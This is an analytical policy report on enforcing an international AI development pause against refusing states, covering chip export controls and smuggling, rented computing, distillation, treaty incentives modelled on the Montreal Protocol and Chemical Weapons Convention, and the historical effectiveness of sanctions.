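But developing the technology independently is often slow. In 1993, under American pressure over missile controls, Russia dropped a plan to teach India how to make cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel. India began developing its own and first flew one successfully in January 2014. With Russia's help, India might not have started its own programme so soon, but it would probably have had the technology many years earlier. South Korea and Argentina gave up instead of replacing their foreign suppliers.

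Access to foreign technology does not reliably prevent self-reliance either, because a determined state can learn while it buys. India used its years of open trade to build the industry it later relied on during the embargo, and China had received much of the equipment for its first uranium enrichment plant before Soviet help ended. Soviet chemical plants, however, stayed dependent on imported Western equipment.

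For a pause, it matters whether the refuser would become self-sufficient before the coalition had finished its safety work. A 20-year delay, like the one to India's rocket engines, would be long enough for most proposals. A six-year delay, like the one between America ending nuclear cooperation with Britain and the first British bomb, would cover a short slowdown but not the decades that the MIRI draft allows for. The coalition would also have to cut off supplies early, because a refuser that had already filled its data centres with imported chips could train on them for years while its own factories caught up.

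## Withholding AI chips, computing and models

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022, giving four years of evidence on how well this works. Washington aimed to keep its lead and to keep the chips from the Chinese military, not to enforce a pause. But a coalition trying to slow a refuser would depend on the same few companies and face the same smugglers.

### Who makes AI chips

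Engineers design a chip, and a factory prints the design onto silicon wafers. To print the finest patterns, the factory needs a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The finished processor goes into a package beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Thousands of tiny wires connect the two, as Epoch AI explains, because even a fast processor sits idle if data reach it too slowly.

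| Step | Leading suppliers | Where they are based | China's own suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, well ahead of AMD, Google and others | United States | Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon and several more |
| Manufacturing at 3 nanometres or below | Three: TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | SMIC, at about 7 nanometres |
| EUV machines | One: ASML | Netherlands | None in production |
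| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea (two), United States | CXMT, about two generations behind |

Japan has no leading company at any of these four steps, but its suppliers make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in advanced chipmaking, and Tokyo Electron makes the machines that apply them. American companies also sell much of the other factory equipment and most of the design software. Washington uses this to control what foreign companies sell through its "foreign direct product" rules, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. It added new rules of this kind in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*).

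China's main source of leverage is rare earths, metals used in the magnets of cars, missiles and factory machinery. It refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. In 2025 it held back export licences for rare earths and magnets, which threatened production lines around the world, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers. A year later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, lowered the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to cover most of those chips as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had too little computing power to be much good for training large models but enough memory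 to run them well.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security blacklisted 140 more organisations and restricted high-bandwidth memory for the first time. The Biden administration added two more rules in its final days. One made chip factories presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chip sales, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

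Trump's policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, and in July it promised to license them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested this was in exchange for rare-earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such trade. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies owned by those already on it. It soon suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), during a truce in which China also suspended new controls on rare earths.

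The biggest relaxation of export controls came in January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would refuse applications to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing power as an H100 but more memory. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS judges each application on its merits. The seller has to show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test each shipment. China may receive at most half as many of each product as American customers do.

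The old presumption of refusal still applied to Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. In May the Bureau of Industry and Security had to remind exporters that they needed a licence to supply such operations (*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

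The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, deals with rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The rule also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

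Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that, unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The administration was divided over overseas sales of Nvidia's chips, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act would put controls on rented computing into law, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says both were still pending in early December. Rhodium Group also describes a Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to verify that each chip stays where they were allowed to send it.

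### How much computing power China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI puts the figure at 6 per cent at most.

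Even this overstates what Huawei can do without foreign parts. It had stockpiled Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, which it obtained through two Chinese design firms. Epoch AI expects it to use up these stocks in 2026. Chinese factories can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million will use slower memory, which makes them less useful for many tasks.

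Chinese memory production is growing fast, but Nvidia's chips are improving too. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and will get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. If Huawei relied on Chinese memory, it would therefore produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made that year, it would reach 11 per cent.

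Other Chinese companies also design chips, so the national total is higher than Huawei's, but they face the same shortage of advanced factories and memory.

These percentages matter in a race, where each side wants more computing power than the other, but under a pause a refuser only needs enough to pass a fixed level. Huawei's output for 2026 equals, on paper, 29 times the 30,000 H100s needed for a three-month run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The 240,000 chips with Chinese memory would by themselves equal about 120,000 H100s, enough for four such runs at once. Frontier developers now use more than 10^26 FLOP and also need a lot of computing power for experiments, but China could probably attempt a frontier-sized training run using only chips it made itself.

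Export controls have limited how many large training runs and experiments China's developers can carry out, and how quickly they can build new data centres, but they have not made frontier training impossible. A coalition could use these limits to gain time, but it couldn't rely on chip controls alone to keep China below a ceiling for many years.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It puts the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

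The researchers simulated two smuggling methods rather than counting confirmed cases. One method used small resellers in third countries, and the other used cloud companies set up as fronts. The researchers based the inputs on press reports where they could but had to guess many of them, so running the model many times produced a wide range of outcomes. At the median, smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, but the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent.

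The figures for 2026 are much larger. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the power consumption assumed earlier for a large cluster, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this equipment must have passed through other countries, because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. Servers that China received through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

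Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server held the usual eight. The public statistics are therefore evidence of smuggling on a very large scale, but they account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to its customers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

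BIS has had few resources to stop chip smuggling. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably earned about $140 million from just three reported cases, while BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement. CNAS recommended a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers, and software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip isn't in China. These measures would also help a coalition enforce a pause against any state or actor that refused to join.

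Suppliers can act quickly when they expect to be punished. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule also followed scrutiny of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had made deals with Nvidia for $12 billion of AI chips. Some of those chips may have gone to China.

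### Rented computing

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in another country's data centre and use them over the internet. For most of the time since 2022, Washington controlled where the chips went much more tightly than who used them. The November rule tries to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of what the rule says about the legality of earlier rentals as open to challenge.

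The licence requirement applies once a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides Chinese and other covered customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. At typical utilisation, that many chips would take 38 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would ban training, and about ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold therefore rules out frontier training without a licence, but it is too high for a treaty as strict as MIRI's.

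Some rentals will continue. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Nanos and colleagues also point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Renting out chips would give a coalition more control than selling them, because the owner can cut off a customer. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in a piece published by CNAS that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. The owner would also have to monitor customers, since one could finish a prohibited training run before anyone noticed.

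### Learning from a stronger model

A developer short of chips can save computing power through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. Developers commonly distill their own models, and the practice is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. Both companies recently tightened those limits, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026).

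On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. In November, an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

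Both sides have a stake in the answer they give, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle the question. Only two of the 22 notable Chinese models that CNAS counted were trained on Chinese chips, so American hardware mattered as well. A coalition could use the answer to decide whether to put more effort into guarding models or chips.

Stopping distillation is difficult because a company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its answers. The company can verify who its customers are and look for suspicious use, but a refuser can work through intermediaries. During a halt, a refuser could keep learning from the frozen models as long as companies kept selling access to them. A coalition could withhold its strongest models from the public, but its companies would lose revenue and its citizens would lose the benefits of using them.

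### If China stays outside

A coalition of the United States and its allies would control the best suppliers at every step of the supply chain. It could stop the H200 sales Washington now allows, tighten the limits on rentals and do more to keep HBM out of China. It could also stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing the machines SMIC already has. Rhodium Group identifies this servicing as a gap in the controls.

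None of this would remove the chips already in Chinese data centres. China could use those to catch up in the first year of a pause, so cutting off new supplies would make only a modest difference at first and a larger one later. If China had two million H100-equivalents, for example, and could add only as many each year as Huawei makes in 2026, its computing capacity would take about 27 months to double, rather than the six months that Gan assumes. The time available to respond to a Chinese programme would then shrink much more slowly during a long pause.

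China could also retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. The H20 ban lasted only about three months, and rare earths were probably part of the reason the US dropped it. A coalition that wanted to withhold chips for longer would first need stocks of rare earths and magnets, or other suppliers, and new refineries take years to build.

### If China joins and a third state refuses

A coalition would be strongest if it included both China and the United States. Those that refused to join could not buy chips from Huawei if Nvidia turned them down. China would have no reason to threaten the coalition's supply of rare earths, and Chinese buyers, who account for much of today's chip smuggling, would lose their main reason to pay smugglers.

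Withholding chips under a pause would still require much stricter controls on smuggling, because an amount that barely changes the balance between two superpowers could turn a minor refuser into a serious one. For a country with as many chips as China, 140,000 smuggled chips are a useful addition, but they would be enough for a small state to carry out four training runs of 10^26 FLOP each at the same time.

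The coalition would also have to consider the chips it had already sold. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is building very large data centres with American chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its controls on the country in July 2026. The Emirates have given no sign that they would refuse a pause, but the coalition would be safer if it settled the terms for inspection and shutdown before more chips arrived.

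### If the United States stays outside

The remaining chipmaking countries could do serious damage to American AI companies. Without TSMC, Nvidia would have to move its designs to Intel or to factories in the United States, some of which TSMC owns. Micron could not quickly replace the memory that SK Hynix and Samsung supply. Intel would need ASML to deliver and maintain its EUV machines.

If the United States refused to join, it would start with the most computing power and would not need to catch up with anyone. A cut in supplies would slow the growth of its data centres, but its developers would carry on with the chips they had. The controls might take a year or two to have much effect on training, and the pause could have failed by then.

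The United States could also retaliate at several points in the chip supply chain. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California, and chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American equipment and design software. The foreign direct product rules would allow the United States to forbid sales to the countries that had cut it off. Each side could stop the other from making advanced chips, which might slow AI down everywhere but would do enormous damage.

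### Whether the controls have built up China's chip industry

China's chipmakers have gained market share at home. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, attributed Nvidia's decline to geopolitics and China's push for self-reliance. Rhodium Group thinks the 2022 controls greatly accelerated that push.

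Nvidia and the Trump administration concluded that America should keep selling chips to China. Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", so that Huawei would have fewer customers and less money to improve its chips.

Rhodium Group doubts that this would work. Chinese companies will buy Nvidia's chips while they can, but they will keep investing in an alternative because Washington has cut them off before. If the United States allows better chips to be sold whenever Huawei improves, Beijing gains another reason to help Huawei improve. The Chinese government has also discouraged purchases. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to cancel orders for Nvidia's AI chips (InnovationAus, *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*).

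Chinese suppliers can also gain a larger share of their home market without catching up with American ones. Li's (2026) *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* reported that Chinese suppliers had passed half of the market by July, but that Nvidia still dominated frontier training. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

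The controls have probably given Chinese chipmakers more customers and more government support while denying them the machines they need to make the best chips. For the next few years, the second effect looks much larger. SMIC packs about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to get round this by stacking processors vertically, but its first AI chip to use the technique is not due until 2030.

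If China learns to make these machines, foreign suppliers will have little left to withhold from it. Huawei could also sell chips to other refusers. It can't spare many now because Chinese companies want more than it can make. But a coalition that left China outside for a decade would have to plan for a second large source of AI chips.

### Whether they have cost the goodwill a deal needs

Washington's shifting chip policy has given Beijing another reason to doubt that signing a deal would end the controls. Washington banned a chip, lifted the ban, described the ban as a bargaining tool, and then said it hoped to make Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

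American officials were preparing for Beijing to respond to the November rule, but Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen that week, so the controls haven't made negotiation impossible. The controls may even give China a reason to negotiate, since an agreement could relieve its chip shortage.

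## Treaty terms that reward joining and penalise staying out

A treaty could reserve several benefits for its members, including relief from a chip shortage. If membership brings enough trade, money or technology, a state may join before anyone has to punish it. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has studied when this works, mostly in environmental treaties.

### How joining can start to pay

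A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Each country therefore does best by leaving the cuts to others, however many have already agreed to make them. Economists call this free-riding, and a treaty whose only terms are the cuts themselves does nothing to discourage it.

Trade is easier to use as a reward because it takes place between pairs of countries, and either can withhold it. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) models a treaty whose members supply a shared benefit, trade freely with one another and put tariffs on everyone else. The first country to join loses trade with the rest of the world. As more join, members gain trading partners and outsiders lose them. Once the number of members reaches a tipping point, countries do better by joining than by staying out.

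One example has five identical countries. Each country that joins gives every country, including itself, 2 points. A country that stays out keeps 5 points it would have spent by joining. Free trade with each partner is worth 3 points, but tariffs between members and outsiders reduce that to zero.

| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade terms | Stay out, no trade terms | Join, with trade terms | Stay out, with trade terms |
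|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 17 | 2 | 17 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 22 | 13 |

Without trade terms, a country always scores 3 points more by staying out. With them, joining becomes the better choice once three other countries have joined. A fourth member then gets 8 points from the shared benefit and 9 from trade, for a total of 17. If it stayed out, it would get 6 from the shared benefit, the 5 it kept by not joining, and 3 from trading with the one other outsider, for a total of 14.

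The difficulty is getting to three members. If nobody joins, each country gets 17 points, and a country that joined alone would drop to 2. A treaty can remove this risk by taking effect only after enough countries have ratified it, so a government that signs loses nothing if too few others do. Barrett (2022) describes the sequence: each country decides whether to take part, the members decide together whether to act, and the outsiders then decide whether to follow.

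Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with groups of five students at two German universities. When a single player could impose the trade terms on the group, 19 of 20 groups tried them and 15 of those succeeded. When trade was worth only 1 point per partner, the tipping point rose to four players and fewer than half succeeded. The terms worked much better when they applied only once enough players had committed. Nearly every group that adopted them under that rule succeeded, though a quarter of the groups never adopted them when trade was worth little.

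In the example, outsiders can retaliate with their own tariffs. The economist William Nordhaus assumed in his well-known "climate club" proposal that they would promise not to retaliate, but Barrett and Dannenberg think no country would keep that promise. With retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, and there is no tipping point if free-riding is worth more than trade with all of them.

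### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of such a treaty is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It could take effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which they had done by January 1989. Under the current text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members may exempt a non-member that submits data showing it keeps to the treaty's limits.

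China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they did not want to pay to fix a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed that rich countries would pay into a fund to cover poorer members' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By July 2007 the fund had received $2.27 billion (Barrett, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, 2008). Poorer countries also got later deadlines. Membership became universal in September 2009 (Ozone Secretariat, *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification*, 2009).

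Barrett calls the trade ban the main incentive to join and says that the threat alone was enough. Brack, who studied the treaty's trade provisions, also concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting members. Statistical studies have produced mixed results. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners in ratifying, and concluded that most acted without regard to what others did. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how countries' decisions affected one another. Barrett and Dannenberg cite this work as showing that, because of the trade ban, early members drew others in. The two findings may be compatible, because a country could respond to the total size of the membership without following its biggest trading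 partner.

The treaty spurred work on substitutes for CFCs, which counts against the rival explanation that companies already had cheap ones. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tracked 14 candidate substitutes in patents and scientific articles and compared them with similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987. The treaty raised patenting by about 400 per cent on the main estimate and 135 per cent on a more cautious one. Patenting rose gradually, whereas it should have jumped as soon as governments signed if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

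Some early cuts were cheap, such as those made through recycling, but refrigeration and air conditioning needed new chemicals. The 1987 text required only a 50 per cent cut by 1998. As substitutes improved, members agreed to a complete ban. Cheap substitutes explain much of the treaty's success, but they became cheap in large part because of the treaty.

Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the trade ban, the fund and the falling costs, because all three arrived within a few years of each other. China and India held out until they were offered money, which suggests that the ban would not have been enough for them. Barrett also concedes that conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to sell the replacements.

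Rewards also need renewing. Experts put the fund's needs for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November the members settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its limits on trade with non-parties are strictest for the chemicals that are least useful for peaceful purposes. From the first day, members could not trade with non-parties in chemicals that have almost no use except in weapons. Three years later the ban widened to a second list, which includes ingredients for inks and pesticides. A non-party can still buy chemicals on a third list, which industry uses in bulk, if its government certifies that they are for peaceful use.

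The coming ban helped persuade the United States to join. American chemical companies warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

By 2025 the convention had 193 members and only four states had not joined. Israel had signed but not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed. Egypt has long tied its membership to Israel's nuclear weapons, and North Korea probably has a large chemical arsenal. Syria joined in 2013, but only under threat of American air strikes. The trade ban worked on countries with chemicals to sell but did little to move those that saw a military reason to stay out. An AI coalition should expect a similar division.

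### Civilian nuclear help in exchange for restraint

The NPT relies more on rewards. Under Article IV, members that can do so are to help others develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. But a benefit like this gives outsiders little reason to join if they can buy it anyway. Outsiders could buy much of the same help until suppliers tightened their rules in 1992, and India regained access in 2008 without joining.

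Civilian help can also spread the ability to build weapons, as India showed with its Canadian reactor. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek the bomb, partly because foreign suppliers could spot a weapons effort and punish it by cutting off fuel.

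Miller's point is a reason to offer rewards that a coalition can later withdraw. A supplier keeps leverage over a country whose reactor needs imported fuel. A coalition would keep similar leverage if it gave states access to a supervised data centre, but not if it delivered AI chips to them.

### AI proposals built on the same logic

Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international body should certify whether each country's regulation of AI meets a common standard. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Certification might require a country to apply both restrictions, so each new member would increase the trade that a country loses by staying out.

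The ban on goods made with AI is the weak point. The Montreal Protocol's drafters considered a similar ban on products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and experts found it was not feasible. A customs officer would have even more trouble telling whether a company had used an uncertified model to design a car part. Certification would have one advantage over membership, though, because a certifying body that judged territories by their rules might be able to certify Taiwan without settling whether it is a state.

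In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries, and keep chips from states that might undermine the arrangement. He named the proposal after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The "Secure Chips Agreement" proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would likewise reserve the most advanced chips for states that track them and accept international safeguards.

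MIRI's plan combines supervised computing for members with a ban on importing AI services from non-members. MIRI expects the penalty for staying out to grow because non-members' chips will wear out and become obsolete. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would allow only members to own or run AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

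A ban on AI services is more practical than one on everything made with AI, since a coalition could stop payments and block large providers. It would hurt companies that need foreign customers to pay for their data centres. It would have less effect on a government willing to fund AI development itself, and it would not stop people in member countries from downloading an open-weight model.

### Whether AI has a tipping point

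In the five-country example, free-riding is worth 3 points and trade with the other four countries is worth 12. The gain from free-riding stays the same however many countries join, but in AI it would probably rise, because each developer that stops gives the remaining ones a better chance of finishing first.

Suppose that each country that stops adds 3 points to what an outsider gains by carrying on. As the number of other members rises from none to four, an outsider now gets 17, 19, 21, 23 and 25 points, while a country that joins still gets 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. An outsider gets more at every stage, so there is no tipping point. Even if each country that stopped added only 2 points, a country would get more by joining only once all four others had joined.

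This problem is most serious for the United States and China. Most other countries have no frontier developer and little chance of overtaking one, so the prize is worth very little to them. They also need imported chips, and MIRI notes that most countries with large numbers of chips depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. A tipping point probably exists for these other countries if both the United States and China are members. It would be much harder to create if one of the two stayed out, because cutting it off would badly hurt its trading partners, and it could offer them chips or markets of its own.

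Whether trade penalties work also depends on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. A government that believes it would probably kill everyone has no reason to want to win the race, and needs no trade penalty to stop. If a government thinks the risk is small, or that its own developers can manage it, few trade losses would outweigh what it expects to gain from winning. Evidence that changed its mind about the risk could therefore do more than a higher tariff to persuade it to join.

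Harsher penalties can also backfire. Barrett warns that members may weaken a treaty's obligations so that they never have to impose severe punishments. Members of an AI treaty could do this by setting the compute ceiling so high that no important state would have a reason to refuse to join.

These terms also work slowly. China took nearly four years to join the Montreal Protocol, and the protocol took 22 years to reach universal membership. That pace would suit a coalition trying to bring in dozens of smaller states during a long pause, but a capable holdout might need only a year to catch up.

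## Sanctions and pressure from allies

If a coalition can't wait for a state capable of building frontier AI to join the pause, it can put pressure on that state. It can cut off the state's trade and finance or, if the state is an ally, threaten to stop defending it. Unlike chip controls, which slow a programme whatever its government wants, sanctions work only if they change the government's mind.

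### How often sanctions work

The most quoted success rate for economic sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, who collected 115 cases between 1914 and 1990 and counted 40 successes, or about a third. They scored each case from 1 to 4 both for how far the side imposing sanctions got what it wanted and for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and called 9 or more a success. A partial result to which sanctions made a "modest contribution" could therefore count as a success.

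Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. Force had settled 18 of the others, including India's dispute with the state of Hyderabad, which the Indian army conquered in four days. Of the rest, eight produced no real concession, six were trade disputes, and three had unclear evidence. After removing cases that didn't belong in the dataset, he counted five successes in 85 cases, or 6 per cent. Three of the five were over trivial issues, such as whether El Salvador would release three prisoners.

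Pape's recount shows how much the reported success rate of sanctions depends on what researchers count as a success. Pape was asking what sanctions achieve by themselves, so the recount doesn't measure how often they help when a government also uses force.

In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer later extended the count to 224 episodes and again found that about a third succeeded. Sanctions worked 46 per cent of the time when the two countries had been on cordial terms and 18 per cent when they had been antagonists. Since 1970, US sanctions have succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the United States acted alone and 44 per cent when it had partners. Some of that gap may arise because partners are easier to find when the goal is more achievable. Hufbauer also warns that a large coalition can weaken its sanctions to get everyone to agree.

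The original dataset classed nuclear non-proliferation and human rights as "modest" policy goals. A government that expects superintelligence to decide its future would not see a pause as modest. Sanctions with more ambitious aims, such as weakening a rival's military, have succeeded in 15 of 53 episodes since 1970.

### Why the visible cases are mostly failures

Counting only the sanctions that governments impose misses the states that gave in to the threat of them. Suppose 30 states want a nuclear weapon, 20 of them depend heavily on the United States, and the United States credibly threatens to sanction any that tries to build one. Eighteen of the dependent states never start. The other two start because they doubt the threat, then give up once sanctioned. The ten less dependent states start and continue despite sanctions. A researcher who studies only the 12 sanctioned states finds two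 successes, or 17 per cent, even though the threat and the sanctions together stopped 20 of the 30.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that American sanctions have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. Sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since.

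Miller later turned the argument into a book, which four scholars reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that sanctions stopped only three of the 22 programmes in Miller's data that had already begun. Another, Julia Macdonald, points out that the supplier group appeared at about the same time as the American laws, which makes their effects hard to separate. Miller does find that dependence on the United States mattered after 1976, even after accounting for NPT membership. The deterrent effect is probably real, though nobody can identify the states that would otherwise have built a bomb.

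If the same thing happened under an AI pause, a credible threat of sanctions would deter most dependent states from refusing. The remaining refusers would mostly be those least responsive to sanctions.

### Allies that relied on American protection

South Korea is the clearest case of pressure from an ally succeeding. President Park Chung-hee reportedly told scientists to build a bomb by 1977, according to the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (2017). In June 1975 Park said publicly that the country would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if the United States withdrew its nuclear protection, as *Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* recounts. That summer American diplomats began pressing South Korea to drop the reprocessing plant it was buying from France, and they later warned that the wider alliance was at stake.

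Park ended the French negotiations in January 1976 and backed down on the weapons programme that December, according to the CIA report discussed in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, agreed with his Canadian counterpart that the United States and its allies had delivered a "knockout blow" (History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*).

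Taiwan gave in more often but less sincerely. In September 1976 it promised the United States that it would do no more reprocessing. Inspectors found suspicious work at its nuclear research institute a few months later, and in 1978 the Americans found signs of a secret enrichment programme. Each time, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo made a new promise. He also complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Burr (2007) describes these events in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, using declassified documents.

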